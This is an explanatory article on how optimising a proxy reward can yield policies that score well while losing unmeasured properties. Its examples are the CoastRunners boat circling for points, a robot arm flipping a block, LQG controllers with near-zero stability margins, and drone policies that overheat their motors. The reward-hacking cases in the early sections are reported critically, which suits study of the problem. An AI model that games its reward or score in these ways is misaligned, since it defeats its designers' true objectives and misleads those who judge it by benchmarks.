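# Reward-chasing in learned policies: how a candidate can pass its benchmarks and lose safety properties nobody measured

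## What a reward measures and what it leaves out

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat follows a very simple one, turning on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. Engineers call a policy a controller when it runs a physical system, such as a motor or an aircraft. Researchers now obtain many policies by learning. They define a numerical score, called the reward, and use a search procedure to look for a rule that scores highly, instead of writing the rule themselves. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that does this by trial and error.

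In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit the method with producing a program that beat a leading Go professional with moves no expert expected, and policies that control the plasma in a fusion reactor. But a search that selects by score selects only for what the score measures. If the score leaves out stability, security or respect for a limit, the winning policy can be worse on those properties than a lower-scoring one, and its test results may not show this.

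### How a score selects

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. The reward doesn't identify which action was right. The total covers a whole episode, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less, so a policy can learn to take an action with a low immediate reward if it leads to higher rewards later.

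Training is one way to select by score, and best-of-n sampling is another. A developer leaves the language model unchanged, asks it for, say, a hundred answers to the same question, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning as the two usual ways to raise the score from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

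Evolutionary search runs every member of a population, keeps the high scorers, makes random variations of them and repeats. It scores each member on the whole run and ignores the individual steps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that evolved this way. Its designers wanted an oscillator, but the circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

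These procedures work quite differently, but each produces a series of candidates and tends to move towards those with higher scores. A candidate here is a policy, a model update or a piece of code that someone proposes to adopt because it scored well. A candidate's behaviour can affect its chance of selection only by changing its score.

### Proxy reward and true objective

The true objective is what the designers want, including the requirements they did not write into the score. The proxy reward is the score the search optimises. The two rarely match, often for good practical reasons.

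One reason to reward a substitute is that a learner may reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Dharna and colleagues describe the dungeon game NetHack, where a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A beginner practically never manages this, so a reward for winning alone would be zero in almost every run. Researchers therefore train on the game's points, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels killing monsters. With language models, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the usual substitutes: human annotations, labels from another AI system, and programs that check the output.

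In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the reward counts only the attic. The table below adds an electricity charge of 0.1 per room to their example.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy reward (attic only) | Proxy reward minus electricity | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
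| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |

Without the penalty, the proxy gives the same score to a robot that cleans only the attic and one that cleans the whole house, so chance decides which is chosen. With the penalty, the robot that cleans only the attic scores higher. It leaves the kitchen dirty, which the owner never asked for, because the score counts the tiny saving from skipping the other rooms and ignores the large loss in cleanliness. The state of the kitchen is an unmeasured property, a requirement that neither the reward nor the later tests check.

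Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues show that if the reward counts the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it never gives a higher score to a policy the owner would rank strictly lower. Such safe cases are rare under their strict definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, however, that a proxy's capacity to mislead does not determine whether the trained policy is harmful, let alone catastrophic, so someone has to examine the policy itself.

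### Why the benchmark shows nothing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare candidates. For some purposes, it is an independent check. For example, a robot that had only memorised the floor plan of its training house would do badly on a benchmark built from new houses.

A benchmark that measures only what the reward measures cannot detect problems the reward leaves out. Suppose a candidate has two qualities, a and b, and both the reward and the benchmark depend on a alone. Two candidates with equal a and very different b then get the same score. More test runs give a more precise estimate of a but no information about b. The problem is worse if increasing a reduces b. Optimizing for the reward then raises the benchmark score while b declines, and anyone who chooses by score has a reason to adopt the candidate with the lower b.

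Real benchmarks usually differ from the reward in some respects, but they can detect the loss of a property the reward omits only if something they measure responds to that property. Testing on new data does not help if the benchmark measures the same quantities as the reward.

A review is any check on a candidate whose result was not part of the score that selected it, such as a stability calculation, a security scan, or a person watching the system run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for covering users on the ground and learns to hover near them while its battery runs dangerously low. Its reward stays high, but developers would see the problem in a separate battery log.

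Whether a check counts as a review depends on how developers use it as well as what it measures. If they retrain repeatedly until a candidate passes the security scan, the scan has in effect become part of the score, and a pass is weaker evidence of security than it was the first time.

### The names for the problem

"Reward-chasing", an informal phrase for what such policies do, suggests that they want reward, but the mechanism does not require this. Dharna and colleagues remark that the NetHack programs did not know their behaviour was undesirable; training had favoured whatever earned points. Manheim (2019) noted in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that failures of this family have various names. Three of these names recur constantly in the literature.

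Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once an authority uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A quantity that correlates with a goal under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once it becomes a target.

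*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to establish reward hacking as a research topic. It focused on accidents in practical machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour, at a time when much discussion of AI risk concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. It set out five problems that researchers could begin to test. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise from a wrong objective. The other three concern goals that are impractical to check often, harmful experiments during learning, and conditions that change after training.

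Amodei and colleagues also argued that bad rewards have general causes, which answers the objection that each one is a single designer's mistake and can be fixed by being more careful. For example, a designer can often reward only what a sensor reports, and a complicated system offers more ways to game its score than a simple one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used "reward hacking" more narrowly than is usual today. It applied the term only to a policy that games its score, and classed damage to things the score ignores as side effects. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition, also count it as reward hacking when a cleaning robot neglects rooms that its reward leaves out. Their wider sense, gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers performance on the true objective, is more useful for comparing cases.

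Specification gaming became a common label after Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, gathered scattered anecdotes into one list. The term covers evolutionary search as well as reinforcement learning, and the list reserves it for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a loophole that yields a high score is a good sign for a researcher who uses video games to test learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a way to achieve its stated objective. The same loophole is a failure for someone who wants the task done. A high benchmark score can therefore be good evidence that the algorithm works even when the policy fails at the intended task.

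### Omission, mismeasurement and misgeneralisation

People often use these names for situations that have different causes and need different repairs. The cleaning robot can illustrate all of them.

A reward may omit a property the designer cares about. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only the task, the robot will probably knock the vase over if doing so gives it even a tiny advantage. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a building contains too many such objects for anyone to list. Checking the score's accuracy does not reveal these omissions, because the score is accurate about everything it covers.

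A reward can also measure the right property badly. If the robot earns reward when its camera shows no dirt, it can do well by switching off the camera. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Here the designers had thought of the right property, so the fix is to measure it better.

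A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the reward counts all three rooms properly, but the dirty rooms in every training house have their lights on. The robot might learn to clean lit rooms, which earns full marks in training but fails in a house where the lights are off. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. More varied training houses might have prevented this, but a better reward would not have.

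The seven cases that follow mainly concern omission, though several also involve mismeasurement. The two sometimes overlap, since a crude measure of a broad goal leaves out much of what the goal contains. The cases do not cover goal misgeneralisation, which requires separate evidence about what a policy learned.

### Four questions for every case

What did the designers reward? What did they leave out? How did the optimisation find the gap? What exposed it?

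In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect finishing the race. They trained a policy on the points and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

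The reward was the game's points, and it left out finishing the race. It also gave too little weight, if any, to collisions. Through trial and error, the boat found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit all three as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

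The gap came from the environment as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the policy would probably not have learned to circle forever with a different layout of targets or without the lagoon, so a designer could have read the rule carefully and still missed the problem. Optimisation pressure, or how hard the search pushes for a high score, also matters. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that has worked well for years can fail when the training method improves.

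The policy scored higher than the human players, so its score did not reveal the problem. The problem was visible in the boat's behavior. It was going in circles while on fire, and it did not need to finish the race to earn a high score.

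## Optimal controllers with almost no stability margin

A controller with a poor stability margin can run smoothly as long as the machine behaves as its designers assumed, then lose control because a motor is one per cent stronger than specified. Unlike with the burning boat, someone watching would see nothing wrong until then.

For some simple linear systems, the controller with the best possible score is too fragile to install. Engineers have formulas for both this controller and its stability margin, so a weak algorithm or a shortage of data can't explain the fragility.

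### Gain margin and phase margin

A feedback controller measures a system, sends a command, and measures again to correct the result. Engineers call the system the plant, and they call the plant and controller together the closed loop. The loop is stable if disturbances die away. In an unstable loop they grow, as they do when someone adjusts a shower whose hot water takes several seconds to arrive. The person turns the tap, feels no change, and turns it further, then turns it back too far when the water arrives too hot.

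Stability depends on both the strength and the delay of the plant's response. The plant gain is the size of the response relative to the size of the command. If a motor delivers 10 per cent more torque than the model predicts, the true gain is 1.1 times the nominal one. The gain margin is the range of such factors within which the loop stays stable.

The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate. Engineers give it in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle, because a given delay is a larger part of a fast oscillation than of a slow one. The phase margin and the gain margin are both stability margins, which measure how far the behaviour of the controlled system can differ from the model before the closed loop becomes unstable.

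### Measuring the state and estimating it

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, controls a linear plant when it can measure the plant's whole state. The state is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that determines how the plant will respond to future commands. The designer chooses the weights in a penalty that sums squared deviations of the state and squared commands, and the reward is the negative of this penalty. The best controller multiplies the current state by fixed numbers.

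The LQR cost has no term for stability margins, but LQR controllers have good ones anyway. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains why with a Nyquist plot. If we cut the loop at the plant's input and send in a steady oscillation, we can compare it with the wave that comes back. Each frequency gives one point on a plane. The point's distance from the origin shows how much the wave has grown or shrunk, and its angle shows the lag. At the point −1, the returning wave has exactly the strength and timing to keep the oscillation going if the loop were closed.

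Under some standard conditions, the LQR curve stays at least a distance of 1 from −1, whatever the plant and the weights. A circle of radius 1 around −1 covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Changing the gain moves each point of the curve directly towards or away from the origin, so raising the gain never brings the curve to −1, and lowering it can do so only if the gain falls to half its nominal value. A point at distance 1 from both the origin and −1 forms an equilateral triangle with them, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

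Few machines measure their whole state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, or LQG, adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. The filter uses a model of the plant to predict the next measurement, then corrects its estimate by a fixed multiple of the prediction error. The controller applies the LQR rule to this estimate as if it were the true state. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, this combination has the lowest average cost of any controller that uses only the measurements.

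Early attempts to use LQG control went badly. In *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, Safonov and Fan (1997) recall a classified design study for a Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the LQG controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results and concluded that designs from pure theory needed common-sense changes.

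Safonov and Fan attribute both results to too little attention to stability margins. Their diagnosis is plausible but hard to check, because they were writing about twenty years later and, for the submarine, relied on remarks by Michael Athans, a consultant on the study. They also mention a 1971 warning from Rosenbrock and McMorran that LQG theory did not ensure an adequate margin when loop gains changed.

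### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978, according to Safonov and Fan, J. C. Doyle used a simple example to show that a Kalman filter can make the margins of an LQG controller vanishingly small. His plant has two states:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ that pushes both states equally. The sensor output is x₁ plus noise of intensity 1. Both states grow without control, so the controller has to keep acting.

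The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A larger q makes deviations more expensive relative to commands. Two numbers then describe the optimal controller:

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states. The filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error.

Now suppose the true plant responds to m times the command, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial, the characteristic polynomial, is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, which gives two conditions:

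d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Solving them for m gives the bounds on the true plant gain:

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q and σ both at 1,000, f and d are about 33.7 and df is about 1,135. The lower bound is 0.972 and the upper bound about 1.0009. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the plant responds 0.1 per cent more strongly than its model. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the stable range can be narrower than these bounds.

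Stronger weights shrink the range because the gain error, m − 1, is multiplied by df, which grows faster than the allowance for error. Raising q calls for tighter control and increases f. Raising σ makes large disturbances more likely, so the best filter corrects its estimate more sharply, which increases d. The allowance is fixed at 1 in the second condition and grows only with the sum of d and f in the first.

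If the controller can measure both states of the same plant, the loop is stable for every gain above 2/f, with no upper limit. The table compares the two arrangements.

| q and σ | f and d | Upper bound on gain, state estimated (LQG) | Lower limit on gain, state measured (LQR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.0 | 1.0625 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.056 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 1.007 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 1.0009 | 0.06 |

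Raising the weights widens the range of gains that keep the system stable under LQR, but narrows it under LQG. An engineer who had learned to tune controllers on fully measured systems could easily make an LQG controller less robust.

Good gain and phase margins, like those of LQR, do not guarantee a good tolerance of delay. With q at 1, the fully measured loop tolerates a pure delay of about 0.27 time units. With q at 1,000, it tolerates only about 0.045, because the controller reacts much faster and even a short delay takes up a large part of each cycle.

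### A policy search with the same result

A learning algorithm that maximises the same reward searches for the same optimal controller that the formulas gave above. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Doyle's plant. They converted the plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds, set q and σ to 1,000, and searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers. The search took 100 steps uphill on the reward from each of 30,000 random starting points.

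| Controller | Cost | Stable range of plant gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070 degrees |
| Best policy from the search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331 degrees |

The search found a policy whose cost was within 8.3 per cent of the lowest possible. That policy fails if the plant gain rises by 1.1 per cent, a margin too small to be useful for most machines. The optimal policy fails at a rise of less than 0.1 per cent, so a more thorough search would have improved the score and lost most of the margin.

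Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning program would estimate both from many simulated runs. Sampling error therefore cannot have caused the fragility. For the same reason, the experiment does not show how close a standard algorithm with a realistic amount of data would get to the fragile optimum.

The reward depended on deviations and command effort, but not on how the policy would perform if the plant changed. Every evaluation used the nominal gain, so fragility did not lower a policy's score. A separate calculation using the plant's model revealed the small stability margins. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that a policy that works in simulation may destabilise the real machine, and that one trained on a single robot may fail on others of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances.

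Their other example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a faster, lightly damped vibration. Here they report the disk margin, a single number that covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. The optimal LQG controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091, which means that a gain change of about one per cent can be enough to cause instability.

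Venkataraman and Seiler then ran 25 searches over policies too simple to include the optimal controller. The best policies had similar costs, between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, meaning that some tolerated a gain change of only about one per cent and others about 30 per cent. Restricting the search to simpler policies did not reliably prevent small stability margins.

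### Changing the plant during training

Venkataraman and Seiler fix the problem by varying the plant during training. They multiply the command by 1 + δ before it reaches the plant, where δ is a random number between −b and b. They draw a new δ for each round of data collection and average the reward over the draws. The method needs no model of the plant and works both in simulation and on a physical machine.

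It works because fragility now affects the score. The policy in the table above is stable for gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109. With b at 0.1, about three-quarters of the drawn gains fall outside that range, and the cost in those runs grows without limit as the runs get longer, so the search has to find a policy that is stable across the whole range of drawn gains.

Venkataraman and Seiler tried values of b up to 0.4 on both examples. The disk margin and the cost on the original plant both rose with b, so the designer uses b to choose how much reward to give up for robustness. Their evidence is numerical, and they left the theory to later work, so an engineer who uses the method still has to calculate the margin of the resulting policy.

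In Doyle's example, training with larger random disturbances makes the margins smaller, even though this may seem a more obvious way to make a policy robust. By the formula for d, a larger σ increases d, and therefore df. Such training also gives the policy no practice with gain errors, which change the effect of the controller's own commands and, through the measurements, influence its next command. The disturbances come from outside and have the same size whatever the controller does.

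Changing the reward can also help, but the right change is hard to guess. In Doyle's example, lowering the penalty on deviations improves the margins and raising it shrinks them. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such adjustments can be counter-intuitive in more complex problems.

Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, vary the plant at every time step. Multiplicative noise is random variation in the numbers that describe the plant, so its effect grows with the state and the command. In their one-state example, the closed loop multiplies the state by a + δ at each step, where δ has mean zero and variance α. If the average squared state shrinks to zero under this noise, the loop without noise also stays stable under any constant error in a of up to √(a² + α) − |a|. With a at 0.6, a variance of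 0.2 guarantees a tolerance of about 0.15, and a variance of 0.5 about 0.33.

Their test on a model of a vehicle suspension shows what can happen without this precaution. They started from a controller that was stable under multiplicative noise, although its cost was about ten times the optimum. They then optimised it for a cost that ignored the noise. After the tenth iteration, the controller was unstable under the real, noisy conditions, and its cost there rose to infinity. Although the controller could measure the full state, the usual LQR margins did not protect it against this kind of variation.

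The method needs more simulation because noise in the plant makes the gradient harder to estimate. In one small example, Gravell and colleagues needed 100 million simulated runs to estimate the gradient to within 10 per cent, compared with 500,000 without the noise.

### Designing for the worst case

Random variation during training improves robustness on average. H-infinity design, which grew out of the same difficulties with LQG, deals with the worst case directly. The H-infinity norm of a closed loop is the most it can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. If the loop amplifies by less than γ, and the mismatch between model and plant amplifies by no more than 1/γ, a signal that passes through both comes back smaller than it started. The mismatch therefore cannot make the loop unstable.

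*Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use this in a policy search. Mixed design minimises an upper bound on the ordinary cost but considers only policies whose norm is below γ. Robustness is then a constraint, and a policy that violates it is excluded however high its reward. Pure H-infinity design minimises the norm itself.

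Changing the cost can have the same effect as imposing the constraint. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) use a cost that takes the exponential of the accumulated penalty, so that rare runs with very high penalties count heavily. The controller that minimises this cost also keeps the norm below γ. They warn that policy optimisation for ordinary LQR cannot guarantee stability when the model is wrong. This is consistent with the 60-degree guarantee, which covers only changes in gain and phase at the plant's input, because a model can also be wrong in other places.

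Loop transfer recovery is an older method for improving LQG's stability margins. The engineer designs the Kalman filter as if a large disturbance entered at the plant's input, alongside the command. The filter then relies less on its prediction of the command's effect, so an error in the plant gain does less harm.

### Are such cases rare?

Engineers can reasonably object that reports of vanishing margins are uncommon, even though industry widely uses predictive controllers that combine an estimator with an optimiser. Perhaps a competent designer who chooses sensible weights never encounters the problem.

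Recalculating Doyle's example supports part of the objection. The weights are not the main problem, because neither f nor d can fall below 4. Their product is therefore at least 16, and the system becomes unstable if the plant gain rises by more than 6.25 per cent, whatever the weights. The unusual feature is the disturbance, which pushes both states by the same amount at the same time. More commonly, the disturbance enters only at the plant's input, and the table shows the results for that arrangement with q = 1.

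| Disturbance intensity assumed by the designer | Stable range of plant gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| 1 million | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| 1 trillion | 0.47 to about 167 |
| Full state measured, no filter | 0.47 upwards, no limit |

This is loop transfer recovery, and a large enough fictitious disturbance restores almost the whole LQR range. This result also qualifies the earlier finding about process noise, because assuming more noise can improve the margin or destroy it, depending on where the noise enters.

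The plant is not especially difficult to control. Engineers often use a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A PID controller tuned by a standard rule keeps this plant stable at any gain above about a third of the nominal value. An engineer who checks stability margins will find a robust controller for it.

But selecting by score would not find a controller with a good margin. With a disturbance of ordinary size in the ordinary place, the optimal controller still fails if the gain rises by 8 per cent. A designer who assumes a disturbance intensity of one million does so to get a margin, even though the real disturbance is far smaller. Under the real disturbance, the resulting controller scores worse than the fragile one, so a search on the original reward would reject it. If fragile controllers are rare in industry, it is probably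 because engineers check for them. Venkataraman and Seiler add that poor margins can arise even when the plant is stable without any control.

### Learned controllers in recent work

Modern learned controllers are usually neural networks, and the classical calculations do not apply to them directly. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) notes that the disk margin relies on a linear model, which limits its use on real systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) uses the ν-gap to measure how far apart two plants are for the purposes of feedback. For a linear controller, an engineer can compare this distance with the controller's margin to prove that the loop stays stable. But the margin formula does not apply to a neural network, and the distance alone is not enough for a proof.

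*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) states that cumulative cost or return cannot show whether a system is stable. It calculates a probability that the learned policy is stable, and this probability rises as the engineer collects more data.

Longer training can also improve a network's score while making its control worse. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) trained networks to predict the activity of a simulated population of neurons, then used the predictions to steer that activity towards a target. The population's gain, or how strongly it responded, varied, and the basic network had no direct information about it. Extending training from 900 to 6,000 epochs, or passes through the data, improved the network's predictions but increased the average tracking error on the most responsive populations by 1.09 hertz. When the network also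 received an estimate of the gain, the same extra training reduced the error by 1.07 hertz. The experiment measured tracking, not stability, but the hidden quantity was again the plant gain.

Fragile plants are also harder to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded data will fall short of the optimum. The limit is high when the best controller is very sensitive to details of the plant that are hard to estimate from the data. It applies to any algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising linear controller, even if the algorithm is given a longer history of measurements. A variant of Doyle's example is among the cases that need unusually large amounts of data. If learning is slow on such a plant, the cause may be fragility, which a better algorithm will not remove.

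Other researchers try to prove stability after training. The classical method is to find an energy-like quantity that falls at every time step. This is difficult for a learned policy, so Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) generalize this condition in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. They used it to certify policies trained on two standard sets of control benchmarks. Proving that the loop is stable on the modelled plant does not by itself establish how much the plant can change before the loop becomes unstable, so it does not replace a stability margin.

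*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies that a neural controller stabilises every plant whose gain lies within a chosen range around the nominal gain. The proof covers a limited region of starting angles and speeds. The first certified region was smaller than in a companion problem because it had to hold for a whole family of plants, which the companion problem did not require. Training the controller together with its certificate then enlarged the region by 35 per cent.

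*React to Surprises* (2025) describes a class of neural policies in which every member keeps the closed loop stable over a wide range of operating conditions. Training can then search within this class using any reward, data or optimisation algorithm without endangering stability. Such a class may exclude some stable policies that would have performed the task better, and the paper aims to keep that loss as small as possible.

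## Robot policies that wear out their motors

A learned policy can make a drone turn just as its pilot asks while sending its motors commands that jump between high and low thrust many times a second. The drone's body is too heavy to follow each jump, so it flies steadily and scores well on tracking, but the motors heat up, draw more current and wear out sooner. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so if the current follows the command, alternating between zero and full throttle produces twice as much heat as a steady half throttle.

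A simulator that models only the robot's motion doesn't calculate motor temperature, and a reward for tracking or speed wouldn't include it anyway. Commands that wear out the motors are easier to find than a small stability margin because they show up in a recording of normal running, but nothing in the score would prompt anyone to check that recording.

### Why the best command is an extreme one

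A bang-bang controller uses only the largest and smallest commands available. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result, to explain why maximising a reward often leads to such a controller.

Suppose the command a can take any value from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward), and the state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a. The reward depends only on the state, so the present command can affect it only by changing the state. Let p be the future reward gained from a small increase in the state. The part of the total that depends on the present command is then

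k × a, where k = p × g(s)

The principle requires an optimal controller to maximize this quantity at every moment. The quantity is a straight-line function of a, so it is highest at one of the two bounds unless the line is flat. The best command is therefore 1 whenever k is positive and −1 whenever k is negative, even when k is close to 0. If k is 0.01, a full command gains 0.01 and a half command gains 0.005, and the reward does not penalize the extra effort. When k changes sign, the command jumps from one extreme to the other.

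Adding a penalty for motor use changes which command is best. If the penalty is the square of the command a, the controller maximises k × a − a², which peaks at a = k/2.

| k | Best command, no charge | Best command, charge equal to its size | Best command, charge equal to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty equal to the command's size, the policy can leave the motor off, but the command still jumps between off and full power. Only a penalty equal to the square of the command's size produces intermediate commands.

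If k stays at zero for a while, the principle does not determine the command. A bang-bang controller may then have to switch infinitely often in a finite time to keep the state where it should be. A digital controller can switch at most once per time step.

### Solving benchmarks with two commands per motor

A learned policy may not reach the optimum, so Seyde and colleagues tested whether real algorithms produce this behaviour. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, and four learning algorithms with quite different designs. Six of the eight tasks they list have no penalty for the command.

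Policies for such tasks usually draw each command from a bell curve that covers the whole range. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss between the maximum and the minimum. Most of the restricted policies scored about as well as the ordinary ones, and some scored better. The exceptions included balancing a pole on a cart, in a task that penalizes large commands. The restricted policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept incurring the penalty because it could not choose a small command.

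The ordinary policies could choose any command, but on several tasks they mostly chose values near the extremes. This might have been a side effect of exploration, since large commands take a robot to more places during training. To test this, the researchers trained a restricted policy to imitate a finished ordinary one. The imitation worked well on every task except the humanoid, which suggests that the finished policies did depend on extreme commands.

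Seyde and colleagues also lowered the control frequency and made the sensors stick, drop out, lag or return noisy readings. The two kinds of policy coped about equally well, so a team could add all these disturbances to its benchmark and still find no reason to reject a bang-bang policy. The researchers suggest that the robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps. They ran all their tests in simulation, and they warn that this kind of switching can damage real machines.

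These algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, but the derivation does not depend on which algorithm a developer uses.

### Training for smoothness on a real drone

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness or CAPS, subtracts two terms from the quantity that training maximises:

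J − λ_T × (change in command from one state to the next) − λ_S × (change in command between similar states)

Here J is the usual training objective, and the two weights set the strength of each term. The first term discourages sudden changes in the policy's commands over time. The second makes the policy less sensitive to noise. To compute it, the algorithm adds random changes to the current state, about as large as the expected sensor noise, and compares the commands the policy would give.

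A designer could put a similar penalty in the reward, but it would then affect the policy only through a learned estimate of future reward, which may be inaccurate. The CAPS terms depend only on the policy's own commands, so training can apply them directly.

Mysore and colleagues began with a toy problem in which the policy observes the gap to a target and moves by exactly the amount it commands. The ideal command equals the gap, so the best policy is smooth. The learned policies still oscillated around the target, with almost bang-bang behaviour, meaning that they switched abruptly between two extreme commands. Such behaviour can therefore appear even when it is not optimal. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in an oscillating pattern it finds early on.

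They then trained 11 policies for each combination of four algorithms and four standard simulated tasks. CAPS made the commands smoother on average in every combination, but its effect on reward varied. On the pendulum task, the average reward fell for three of the four algorithms. For one of these, DDPG, it fell from −146 to −188 while a measure of rapid switching fell from 47.6 to 7.1, so anyone choosing by reward would have kept the rougher policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward rose for all four algorithms, though it varied widely between training runs.

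The designers of Neuroflight, an earlier learned flight controller, had put a good deal of work into rewarding smooth control in simulation, so they had not simply overlooked smoothness. On the real drone, its commands still oscillated enough to overheat the motors, and only a handful of the trained policies were fit to fly. In their tests on the drone, Mysore and colleagues compared the best of these with their own policies and with a conventional PID controller.

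| Controller | Tracking error in simulation (degrees per second) | Tracking error on the drone (degrees per second) | Current on the drone (amps) | Rapid switching on the drone (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Learned, first smoothness term only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Learned, second smoothness term only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
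| Learned, both terms (CAPS) | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight had the lowest tracking error in simulation, so a developer who selected on that number would have chosen it. On the drone, it tracked about as well as the PID controller but drew nearly three times the current. Checking its commands in simulation would have warned the developer, since its switching measure there was already 3.23, compared with 0.29 for PID.

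CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error on the drone was 79 per cent larger. Mysore and colleagues considered an average error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten of their CAPS policies were fit to fly. Training needed about a tenth of the data.

The comparison covers only one type of drone, and the CAPS policies also had a simpler reward, so the smoothness terms may not account for the whole difference. In a simulated comparison of policies with the same basic tracking reward, however, CAPS kept the tracking error similar and held peak motor use below 20 per cent.

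Filtering the commands after training, as engineers often do with conventional controllers, would be simpler, but it can make a learned policy's control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained network in the toy problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned to control a system without a filter, and adding one changes how the system responds.

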